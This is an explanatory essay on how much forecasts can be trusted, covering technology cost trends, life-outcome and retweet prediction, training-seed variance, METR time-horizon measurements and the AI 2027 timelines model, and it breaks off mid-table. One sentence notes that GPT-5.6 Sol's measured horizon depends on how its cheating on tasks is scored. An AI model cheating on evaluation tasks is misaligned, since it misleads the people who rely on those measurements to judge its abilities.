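To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. These ranged from transistors and DNA sequencing to Japanese beer, though nearly three-quarters were chemicals or metals. For each technology, they picked past dates, estimated the trend from the five yearly changes before each date, and forecast the years that followed. This gave 6,391 forecasts with lead times of up to 20 years.

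The errors grew with lead time roughly as $\tau + \tau^2/m$ predicts, even though the model includes nothing about how the technologies work. But the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to autocorrelation, the tendency of good years to follow good years and bad years to follow bad ones. In their revised model, each yearly change includes 0.63 of the previous year's shock, so runs of good or bad years move costs further from the trend.

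They chose 0.63 because it made the model match the errors. Estimates from the individual technologies averaged only about 0.25, although most of the records were too short to give good estimates. The hindcasts therefore support the prediction of how the errors grow better than they support this explanation of how large the errors are. Allowing for autocorrelation when making the forecasts improved them by only a few percent.

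The choice of technologies may also make the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies because their complete records showed no statistically significant improvement. One was nuclear power, whose cost had risen. A forecaster working before those records were complete couldn't have known which technologies to leave out.

Their forecast for solar panels illustrates the formula. The price had fallen from about $1,910 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, after adjusting for inflation. From 33 yearly changes, they estimated that the price would fall about 10% a year, with a 5% chance that it would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013. By the simple formula, about a third of the variance in that 17-year forecast came from error in estimating the trend, and two-thirds came from future noise.

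Forecasting a technology's cost from how much of it people have produced so far, instead of from the date, removes little of that noise. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two approaches and found that the production-based one, known as Wright's law, did only slightly better. In the vast majority of cases, both made errors in the same direction and of similar size. Some other variable might remove more of the noise.

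### Which years belong to the present trend?

A longer record always looks better under the formula, but only because the formula assumes a constant trend. If the trend has changed, the older years describe a process that no longer exists. Deciding how many years to include is therefore a choice about the model's structure, which the formula can't settle.

Suppose some measure of AI capability doubled 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and 3 times in the last six years, respectively. One forecaster sees a single noisy trend, while another thinks a faster trend began two years ago. Both use the formula to forecast the next three years.

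| | One trend for six years | New trend for the last two |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated trend | 2 doublings a year | 3 doublings a year |
| Growth over the next three years | 64-fold | 512-fold |
| Estimated noise variance per year, $K^2$ | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Variance from future noise | 2.40 | 0.75 |
| Variance from the trend estimate | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| Typical error (standard deviation) | 1.9 doublings | 1.4 doublings |

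(The second forecaster estimates the noise from how far each year falls from the average of its own period.)

The two forecasts differ by a factor of eight. The forecasters also disagree about how much of the error is irreducible, since the second forecaster's estimate of future noise is less than a third of the first's. The second forecaster attributes to a change of trend the variation that the first counts as noise.

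A model with two trends always fits past data at least as well as a model with one, and picking the date of the change after seeing the data can improve the fit further. The smaller noise estimate is therefore not evidence that the second forecaster is right. Six numbers are too few to show which forecaster is.

Experience with other technologies somewhat supports the first forecaster. When Farmer and Lafond lengthened the record from 4 yearly changes to 16, the errors fell about as much as they should if trends were constant. They found several clear breaks in trend, but these were not large or common enough to make forecasting hopeless. Assuming the same of a new technology is a reasonable start if we know nothing else about it. The assumption is weaker for AI because we have specific reasons to expect a change of pace, such as AI's growing part in its own development.

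### 160 attempts to predict the same lives

Farmer and Lafond counted whatever their model left unexplained as noise. To find out whether a better model exists, researchers can give the same data to many people and see how well the best of them does.

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, ran such a contest with data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. The data included 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and the age of nine. Contestants had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They saw the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers held back the rest for scoring.

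They scored the predictions by $R^2$, a measure of forecast skill that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving everyone the average. Of the 160 teams, the best reached about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model did almost as well with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or a closely related measure.

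The $R^2$ scores for different outcomes are hard to compare. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that 6% of families in the training data had been evicted, while 21% had a parent or other main carer who had been laid off, and that $R^2$ doesn't put events with such different frequencies on a common scale. The low scores still mean that nobody predicted any of the outcomes well.

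The teams used a variety of methods but made similar predictions. For every outcome, even the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the truth. Averaging the teams' predictions hardly improved accuracy, and the teams tended to make their largest errors on the same families. The choice of method was therefore probably not the main source of error. But the teams had all learned from the same two thousand or so families, so they could all have missed a pattern that would have been detectable in data on a million families.

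Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, separate these possibilities with an equation. Let $X$ be everything the data record about a child, $Y$ the child's grades and $f(X)$ the prediction. Then

$$E\big[(Y-f(X))^2\big] = E\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid X)\big] + E\big[(f(X)-E[Y \mid X])^2\big]$$

The first term on the right is irreducible error, the variation among children with identical records. The second is learning error, the gap between the prediction and the true average for such children. Suppose two children have identical records, but one gets a grade average of 2 and the other gets 4. The best prediction for both is 3, which gives a squared error of 1. Someone who predicts 3.5 for both has an average squared error of 1.25, of which 1 is irreducible and 0.25 is learning error.

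No two children have identical records across all 12,942 variables, so nobody can observe the irreducible part of the error directly. Lundberg and colleagues instead looked for its causes by interviewing 40 of the families. They chose many of the children because their grades had been much better or worse than the winning model predicted.

Some errors came from events after the age of nine. One girl's father died, her mother became depressed, and the girl later dropped out of school. A boy with a predicted average of 3.15 got 1.75 in a term when he attended online school from the basement and often played video games. Other errors came from things the survey could have recorded but didn't, such as an elderly neighbour who got a girl ready for school each morning. Another child had described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the lowest option, but the survey had no way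 to record that the two physically fought and that her mother sometimes threw her out.

Adding families reduces learning error but leaves irreducible error unchanged. Adding variables can reduce irreducible error but may increase learning error, because there are more possible patterns to learn from the same number of families. Neither would have let a forecaster predict that the girl's father would die. Lundberg and colleagues did not estimate how much of the total error was irreducible, and could not have done so from interviews with 40 families.

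### Sending the same post a thousand times

The families' data might just have been too scarce. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) studied a problem with far more data. They used 852 million tweets from February 2015 to try to predict how many times people would retweet a link, training their models on the first three weeks and testing them on the last.

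The best model reached an $R^2$ of 0.42, or 0.48 on the tweets for which every variable was available. Nearly all of this came from one variable, the average number of retweets on the user's earlier posts. The tweet's topic hardly mattered. Because adding variables had stopped improving the predictions, Martin and colleagues inferred that much of the remaining error was due to chance.

They also cite an earlier model whose predictions were almost exactly right on average but explained only about a third of the variance in individual cascades (the chains of retweets that follow a post). They take this as another sign of randomness, but it is weak evidence. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster can be right on average by giving a 30% chance every day, even if a better forecaster could tell the wet days from the dry ones.

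To look for a limit more directly, they built an artificial network of 7 million users in which posts spread like an infection. Each post had a reproduction number, the average number of new people each sharer passed it on to. They ran the same post from the same user 1,000 times, and repeated this for every combination of 10,000 users and 800 reproduction numbers, for a total of 8 billion runs. Each set of 1,000 runs began alike, as in a twin experiment, so any difference in outcomes within a set was irreducible within the model.

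When every post was equally infectious, a forecaster who knew the starting conditions perfectly could reach an $R^2$ of about 0.93. This ceiling fell to 0.60 when reproduction numbers averaged 0.2 and varied by 15%. It probably fell because a few posts became highly infectious and their spread was especially erratic, which outweighed the extra information that differences between posts give the forecaster. Imperfect knowledge also lowered the ceiling. In a version where every post had a reproduction number of 0.3, $R^2$ fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the typical error in the forecaster's estimate of that number rose from 20% to 30%.

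Martin and colleagues conclude that the realistic limit is not far from what their models achieved. Their simulation shows that chance can matter a lot even with perfect information. It is a less sure guide to the limit for Twitter, because the simulated limit ranges from 0.93 to 0.60 depending on how much posts vary in infectiousness, and they had to assume that variation. They acknowledge that their model of how posts spread is drastically simplified and that other ways of scoring forecasts might give different limits.

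### Training the same AI model again

Training an AI model is one of the few parts of AI development that researchers can repeat exactly, as many times as they can afford. Each run depends on a random seed, a number that fixes random details such as the network's starting values and the order of the training data. If runs that differ only in their seeds produce different results, nobody could have predicted the difference without knowing the seeds.

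In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add long numbers, using 200 seeds for each network size. The networks were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into one group that had learned to handle the longer numbers and another that mostly failed.

As the networks grew, the most common score jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. Someone who trained one network of each size might therefore see either a sudden jump in capability or a smooth improvement, depending on the seeds. A forecaster could not have predicted which networks would succeed, but might have predicted roughly how many would.

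Training large language models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead started with the smallest version of Qwen2.5, a published language model, at half a billion parameters. They made 80 copies, replacing part of the network, including its output layer, with different random values in each. Then they trained each copy further on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%.

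| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | Result across 80 seeds |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most scored close to 0%, unable to answer in the required format |
| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| More than 20% | All scored around 25% or above |

With the 10% mixture, a model three times as large scored about 25% or higher with every seed. The training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text in general, formed a single smooth cluster across the 80 seeds. So general performance can be predictable from a model's size and data even when a particular skill is not.

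It is unclear how much this matters for the most advanced models. Replacing part of a trained network differs from training one from scratch, and the networks in these experiments were tiny by current standards. In most of the experiments, larger networks also succeeded more often, so luck may matter only near the point where a skill first becomes learnable.

Chance differences between training runs also matter less for forecasts of the AI frontier, because these concern the best model anywhere. Suppose a skill appears in 30% of training runs and five companies each train one model. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one model has the skill is $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%. The frontier would therefore be easier to predict than any one company's result.

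### Irreducible for whom?

Once a training run has finished, the company can test whether the model has the skill. This resolves, for its staff, an uncertainty that no outsider could have resolved in advance, though others may remain uncertain. It is therefore unclear whether "irreducible" describes the world at all, or only what a particular forecaster can know.

Engineers call uncertainty aleatory if it comes from chance and epistemic if it comes from ignorance. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) defines uncertainty as epistemic if the modeler sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if she doesn't. A US National Academies panel that reviewed methods for assessing earthquake risk agreed that the classification depends on the model.

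*Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, by Li, puts more weight on the difference between randomness and lack of knowledge. Li holds that the wind on a building really is random and that engineers look at that randomness through "imperfect glasses". But Li also treats any estimate of how random the wind is as epistemic, since more data would improve it. The two views therefore have much the same consequence for a forecaster. Real chance may exist, but she can only estimate how much there is with a model that may be wrong.

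The calculator rule $x_{n+1} = x_n^2 - 2$ shows how badly such an estimate can fail. Suppose someone sees a long list of numbers produced by this rule but doesn't know what it is. If she predicts each number from the one before with a straight line, she will explain essentially none of the variation, and she might call all of it noise. Someone who thinks to square each number and subtract 2 will predict the next one exactly.

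The methods are still useful as bounds on irreducible error. In the equation of Lundberg and colleagues, learning error can't be negative, so irreducible error can't exceed the total error of the best forecaster. The contest therefore shows that the irreducible share of the variance in grades is at most about 80% for anyone with those data. It gives no lower bound, because a future team might do better with the same data.

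Repeated training runs give a lower bound on forecast error. If a forecaster knows everything about a run except its seed, the variation between seeds is error she can't avoid, and someone who knows less will do no better on average. Calculating this bound doesn't require a model of how training works. The Twitter simulation also repeats identical starts, but its bound applies to real tweets only if they spread as the simulated ones do.

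Farmer and Lafond's noise term depends on the assumed form of the trend, so it is neither kind of bound. It is mainly useful as a benchmark. The hindcasts show how wrong simple extrapolation has usually been at each lead time, so a forecaster who reliably does better has shown that some of the "noise" was predictable.

Researchers can only put an upper bound on the irreducible error in forecasts of the overall pace of AI development. They can't rerun the industry's history, as they can a training run, to see how differently it might have gone. A long record of accurate forecasts would show that the irreducible error is small, but a record of failures could mean either that the pace is inherently unpredictable or that the forecasters used the wrong model.

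## How far do errors in the starting point and the growth rate move an AI forecast?

Some forecast error may be irreducible, but much of the rest comes from errors in two numbers in the growth curve, today's time horizon and its doubling time. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, someone who overestimates today's horizon by a factor of two will expect every later milestone 3.6 months too early. An error in the doubling time shifts the forecast date more for milestones that are further away. At today's levels of uncertainty, the starting point probably matters more for milestones less than about a year away, and the growth rate for later ones.

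### One calculation in full

To find when the growth curve reaches a target $H^*$, we set $H_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$ equal to $H^*$ and solve for $t$:

$$t^* = d\,\log_2\frac{H^*}{H_0}$$

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed, and each takes $d$ months.

Suppose today's horizon $H_0$ is 40 hours, the work week that Faisal reported, and the doubling time $d$ is 3.6 months, from the same report. The target is 2,000 hours, about a year of work. That is 50 times today's horizon, or 5.64 doublings, so the forecast is 5.64 × 3.6 = 20.3 months from now, in the summer of 2028. In the table, we change one input at a time.

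| Input changed | Months to target | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | – |
| Today's horizon is 20 hours | 23.9 | +3.6 |
| Today's horizon is 80 hours | 16.7 | −3.6 |
| Doubling time is 7 months | 39.5 | +19.2 |
| Target is 250 hours (1.5 months of work) | 9.5 | −10.8 |
| Target is 20,000 hours (10 years of work) | 32.3 | +12.0 |

The seven-month doubling time is the older trend. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found it for the period since 2019 but noted that growth might have sped up since 2024. The two targets at the bottom are 22.8 months apart. Two forecasters who worked on AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, used those targets. They could therefore have agreed on every measurement and still given dates almost two years apart.

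### Near and distant targets

Halving $H_0$ adds exactly one doubling, whatever the target. An error in $d$ applies to every doubling on the way.

| Target | Forecast | If today's horizon is really 20 hours | If the doubling time is really 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours | 3.6 months | +3.6 | +3.4 |
| 167 hours (a month of work) | 7.4 months | +3.6 | +7.0 |
| 2,000 hours (a year) | 20.3 months | +3.6 | +19.2 |
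| 20,000 hours (ten years) | 32.3 months | +3.6 | +30.5 |

An 18% error in the doubling time moves the forecast for the one-year target as much as a twofold error in today's horizon does. For the ten-year target, an 11% error has the same effect.

A forecaster can also correct the starting point more easily than the growth rate, because each new measurement replaces the old one. According to the original paper, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in spring 2025. With a doubling every seven months, the frontier would have reached about 12 hours by November 2026, not 40. The comparison is rough, because METR has changed its tasks since then. Someone who updated the starting point to 40 hours but kept the seven-month doubling time would now expect a one-month horizon in early 2028, while someone who used a doubling time of 3.6 months would expect it in mid-2027.

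### How uncertain is today's horizon?

METR gives a range with each estimate. We can convert its width into months of progress by counting the doublings between its two ends.

| Model | METR's range | Width at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.8 to 20.4 hours | 12.6 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3 to 66 hours | 13.1 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 8.5 to 55 hours | 9.7 months |

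These ranges are too wide to ignore when the target is near. On the figures above, a one-month horizon is 7.4 months away, which is less than the width of any range in the table. The top of the range for Opus 4.6 was about 5.5 times the central estimate of 12 hours. If the 40-hour figure were equally uncertain, the frontier horizon could already be 220 hours, which is past the one-month milestone.

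The ranges are wide partly because METR has few long tasks. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) counts about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours of human work, with none over 30 hours. It considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. Running the same tasks more often would help little, because an AI's attempts at a given task tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian found that the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if they were independent. New long tasks would help more, but timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work.

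The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. For the expert estimates used where timings are missing, the factor is four. The longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates, because a recorded time can be long either because the task is long or because the measurement has a large upward error. This probably makes the best models' horizons look longer than they are.

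The third reason is that the best models can complete nearly all of the test's tasks. METR's January 2026 revision, Time Horizon 1.1, added longer tasks because most of the original ones took people eight hours or less. By the end of February, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the expanded set as nearly saturated. METR added the early Mythos Preview to its chart in May, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

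Near the upper end of the test's range, the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. METR demonstrated this by altering the data for Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. The fitted curve assigns almost no probability to failure on very easy tasks, so a few such failures make it slope more gently and reach 50% success at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which lowered the estimate.

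Other changes to the analysis have effects of similar size. Those in the next table come from METR's note, except the last, which comes from *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis that allows for uncertainty in the human times.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon | Effect on a forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a mistaken penalty on steep curves | Up to 20% lower for recent models | Up to 1.2 months later |
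| Use a different success curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | Up to 2.2 months later |
| Use only private tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | 2.7 months later |
| Correct for noise in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0 to 60% | 1.9 months later (0 to 4.8) |
| Count failed human attempts | 28–47% higher | 1.3 to 2.0 months earlier |

METR corrected the first of these in March 2026. It found that most reasonable alternatives lower the recent estimates but usually leave them inside the published ranges. Estimates for older models sometimes fall outside. Nguyen and Fithian's more flexible curve moved some horizons of 2 to 15 minutes outside METR's 95% ranges, which suggests that those ranges don't fully account for the chance that the curve has the wrong form.

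Scoring rules can matter more than any of these changes. Depending on how its cheating is scored, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon can differ by more than 16 months of progress at the current pace.

A forecaster can reduce some of this uncertainty by estimating today's horizon from a trend line through many models instead of from the newest one alone, because independent errors partly cancel. Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans don't cancel, because every model's horizon depends on the same estimates. ErnestScribbler estimates that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move all horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to 4.3 months of growth.

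### Errors that change both numbers

If every measured horizon is too high by the same factor, the estimated doubling time doesn't change. But if only the longest tasks have inflated times, the measured horizon rises too fast as models reach those tasks, which also makes the estimated doubling time too short.

Suppose METR's tasks of around 40 hours really take 20, while its times for shorter tasks are accurate. If the measured horizon rises from 2.5 hours to 40 in 14.4 months, it doubles four times, or once every 3.6 months. The true horizon rises only to 20 hours, so it doubles three times, or once every 4.8 months.

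| What the forecaster corrects | Months to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.3 |
| Starting point only | 23.9 |
| Doubling time only | 27.1 |
| Both | 31.9 |

One mistake about long tasks has made the forecast almost a year too early, and correcting only the starting point would remove less than a third of that error.

The long-run trend is much less sensitive to such errors. METR (2026) points out in a January note on the measure's limitations that the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings. Losing one of 13 doublings lengthens the doubling time by only about 8%, compared with 33% when the trend covers four. ErnestScribbler likewise found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. But the METR note also reports a concern from METR's Tom Cunningham that most of the longer tasks lack human timings, so a systematic error in their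 estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, another possible source of bias. If they did, the recorded times for hard tasks would be too short relative to those for easy tasks, and the horizon would be growing faster than METR's figures suggest.

### How fast is the horizon growing?

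Estimates of the doubling time have fallen as forecasters have given more weight to recent models. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives separate estimates for different periods, which fill three rows of this table.

| Period | Doubling time | Months from 40 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Historical trend, as of August 2025 | About 210 days | 38.9 |
| 2024 | About 185 days | 34.3 |
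| 2025, to August | About 135 days | 25.0 |
| Reported in November 2026 | 3.6 months | 20.3 |

METR's January 2026 revision extended the scale for new models, and it also changed the estimated growth rate across models METR had already tested. With the new tasks, the recent doubling time was about three to four months, depending on which years the trend included.

Evidence from one company suggests that the pace of progress is still uncertain. On November 5, 2026, METR reported on how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the 3.6-month doubling time were uncertain in the same proportion, the 2,000-hour target would be between 13.5 and 31.3 months away.

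The central estimate is also hard to reconcile with a doubling time of 3.6 months. If horizons doubled about every four months in 2024 and 2025 and progress has since become twice as fast, they should now double every two months, which would put the target about 11 months away. The 3.6-month figure may include earlier, slower progress. The report on Anthropic also measured progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which does not necessarily change at the same rate as the time horizon.

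We can now compare the two uncertainties directly. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of today's horizon, measured in doublings, and $r$ the standard deviation of the doubling time as a share of its value. If the two errors are independent and not too large, then for a target $N$ doublings away the standard deviation of the date is roughly

$$d\,\sqrt{s^2 + N^2r^2}$$

Treating the Mythos range as a 95% range gives an $s$ of about 0.69 doublings. Doing the same with the range for Anthropic's speed-up gives an $r$ of about 0.2.

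| Target | Typical error in the date | Share of variance from today's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a month of work) | 2.9 months | 74% |
| 2,000 hours (a year) | 4.8 months | 27% |
| 20,000 hours (ten years) | 6.9 months | 13% |

Errors in the starting point and the growth rate affect the forecast equally at about 3.4 doublings, or a year ahead. The inputs are rough, and using ErnestScribbler's 10% as the uncertainty in the doubling time would move this point to about two years ahead. The calculation also assumes that the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, so it leaves out possible superexponential growth.

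### Which horizon, and for what?

Most people who forecast a time horizon want to know when AI will be able to do something useful, such as replace a programmer. They have to decide what horizon that requires, and their answers can differ as widely as the thresholds of 1.5 months and 10 years. More measurements of current models will not settle which horizon is required. All the tasks METR used in January were self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. In its January note, METR asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone, or only with the feedback a manager would give a human employee. It says there is no right answer, because none of its tasks involve interacting with a person.

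The forecast also depends on how reliable the AI must be. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only a little over one hour. If both horizons grow at the current pace, 80% reliability at a given task length should therefore arrive about a year after 50% reliability. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that even the 80% figures are about ten times too high, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. Correcting for this changes its forecast dates by no more than about a year. The formula gives a similar answer, since a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, or 12 months.

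The type of work can make a larger difference. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks, partly because the models perceived images poorly. That puts such work 19 to 24 months behind software if both improve at the current pace. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with data from inside OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's, equivalent to 18 and 19 months of progress.

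Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than it would have on the METR trend. If so, the lag between real work and the benchmark is growing. Adding 18 months to the benchmark curve would work only if real work lagged by a fixed factor, so the forecaster needs a different doubling time for real work. Four months of data from one company is too little to estimate that doubling time well.

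METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included open-ended tasks relevant to automating AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Companies can train models more easily on work that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, than on choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define or slow to confirm.

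These results don't give a time horizon for judgment, so a forecaster cannot put them into the formula. Someone predicting when AI will automate AI research could use the 40-hour figure for the parts a computer can check, but would have to guess the starting point and the doubling time for the rest.

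## How far does the choice of growth curve move an AI forecast?

Replacing steady doubling with a common form of accelerating growth moves the forecast date of a one-month time horizon by less than two weeks, but the date of a ten-year horizon by about ten months. If growth does accelerate, no fixed doubling time gives the right date for every target, so the error comes from the choice of curve. The timelines model behind AI 2027 is a good case to study because its makers published the code and critics examined it in detail.

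### The AI 2027 timelines model

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when an AI company would first have a superhuman coder. They meant an AI that does the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. It also had to be cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies per human engineer on 5% of its computing power. The simpler of their two methods extends the time horizon:

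1. Start from a horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025. This was the length of task that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 80% of the time.
2. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's central guess was 1.5 months of work, and Lifland's was 10 years.
3. Choose a doubling time, with a central value of 4.5 months, and one of three growth curves.
4. Work out when the curve reaches the target. Then adjust for AI speeding up AI research, for the time it takes to make the AI fast and cheap, and for models that companies have not released.

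| Curve | Each doubling takes | Lifland's weight | Jurkovic's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | The same time as the last | 45% | 50% |
| Superexponential | 10% less time | 45% | 40% |
| Subexponential | 10% more time | 10% | 10% |

They ran the calculation many times with random values for the uncertain inputs, and both forecasters' medians fell in 2027.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal points out that even the "exponential" branch accelerates in calendar time, because step 4 assumes that AI research gets faster as AI improves. The superexponential branch therefore accelerates for two reasons. Most of the dispute is about the 10% rule.

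### Why the superexponential branch has a latest date

Let $T$ be the time that the first doubling takes, and suppose that each later doubling is shorter than the one before by a fraction $\alpha$. The time for $n$ doublings is

$$t_n = T + T(1-\alpha) + T(1-\alpha)^2 + \dots + T(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$$

If we multiply both sides by $1-\alpha$ and subtract the result from the original, everything on the right cancels except the first term and the last:

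$$\alpha\,t_n = T - T(1-\alpha)^n \quad\Rightarrow\quad t_n = \frac{T\left(1-(1-\alpha)^n\right)}{\alpha}$$

However large $n$ gets, $(1-\alpha)^n$ stays above zero, so $t_n$ is always less than $T/\alpha$. With the model's central values, this ceiling is 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, which falls in December 2028.

To see what happens at the ceiling, we can solve for the number of doublings after a time $t$:

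$$n = \frac{\ln(1-\alpha t/T)}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

As $t$ approaches $T/\alpha$, the number of doublings and the time horizon both go to infinity. When titotal calculated the horizon for 2030, the result was a complex number. The simulation avoids this by stopping each run at its target, but the arrival date still has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the target. As titotal observes, an AI with a one-nanosecond horizon would reach a trillion-year horizon before the end of 2029.

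The next table uses the central values and leaves out the adjustments in step 4.

| From | To | Doublings | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months of work | 10.0 | 45 months | 29.3 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years of work | 16.3 | 73 months | 36.9 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months of work | 45.8 | 206 months | 44.6 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years of work | 52.1 | 234 months | 44.8 months |

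Lifland's target for a superhuman coder is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. That difference adds 28 months to the forecast with steady doubling, but less than eight on the superexponential curve. Anyone who adopts the superexponential curve is therefore also assuming that the requirements for a superhuman coder have little effect on the forecast.

### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

The Reddit user mambo-12345 tested the full model by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. According to titotal, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035.

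The median moved because it also reflects the other two branches. From 15 nanoseconds, steady doubling needs almost 36 more doublings, which take more than 13 years at 4.5 months each. The superexponential runs barely respond to this absurd starting point and still finish within a few years, but they make up less than half of the total, so the median falls among the faster of the remaining runs.

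Lifland later accepted that the model gave unreasonable results for very low starting horizons. In his May 2025 update to the Lifland and Jurkovic write-up, he advised anyone who lowers the starting horizon a lot to lower the chance of superexponential growth too. Lifland and his colleagues have since recommended making the doubling time depend on the horizon instead of the date. If a doubling takes 4.5 months at a horizon of 15 minutes, it should take longer at shorter horizons. Under that rule, going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes would take about 159 years.

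The choice of rule also affects how far an ordinary measurement error moves the forecast. Suppose the true horizon in March 2025 was 7.5 minutes, not 15. If we keep the first doubling at 4.5 months, the ten-year target arrives only 0.8 months later. If we tie the doubling time to the horizon, the extra doubling takes 5 months and delays every target by that much. The second rule makes more sense if, as Lifland believes, growth accelerates because longer tasks become easier to master.

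### How the gap grows with distance

The two curves can be compared from today's position, with a horizon of 40 hours and a first doubling of 3.6 months.

| Target | Doublings | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a month of work) | 2.1 | 7.4 months | 7.0 months | 0.4 |
| 2,000 hours (a year) | 5.6 | 20.3 months | 16.1 months | 4.2 |
| 20,000 hours (ten years) | 9.0 | 32.3 months | 22.0 months | 10.3 |
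| 1.3 million hours (about 650 years) | 15.0 | 54.0 months | 28.6 months | 25.4 |
| Infinite | No limit | Never | 36.0 months | – |

The first doubling takes the same time on both curves, but the fifteenth takes 3.6 months on one and about 0.8 months on the other. This difference doesn't depend on the disputed hawkmoth effect, because neither curve is chaotic and we can calculate how fast they separate.

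Structural error therefore matters more for more distant targets. Uncertainty about today's horizon and its doubling time typically moves the forecast date by about 4.8 months for the one-year target and about 6.9 months for the ten-year target. Choosing the wrong one of these two curves moves the date slightly less than that for the one-year target and more for the ten-year target. The two effects are about equal at six doublings.

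This comparison depends on $\alpha$, and "superexponential" covers a wide range of curves. If each doubling is only 1% shorter than the last, 15 doublings take 50.4 months, close to the 54 months they take at a constant doubling time. If each is 20% shorter, they take 17.4 months.

In a comment on titotal's critique, one of the AI 2027 authors said that the superexponential curve hardly affected the bottom line, and that a faster exponential would have attracted less criticism. The first claim is true for any single target. In the original model, steady doubling every 2.9 months would have reached Jurkovic's target on the same date as the superexponential curve, but it would have reached Lifland's target 11 months later than the curve did.

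### Can past results identify the curve?

To see whether the data favour a particular curve, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to the 11 results METR had published. One was the superexponential curve, with a first doubling of 4.6 months and each later one 8.4% shorter. The other accelerated more gently. Both had three adjustable numbers and fitted the past results almost equally well, but the first reaches an infinite horizon by 2030, when the second has reached a horizon of only a few months.

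titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend, and read off when each would reach the two forecasters' targets.

| Curve | 1.5 months of work | 10 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential, each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
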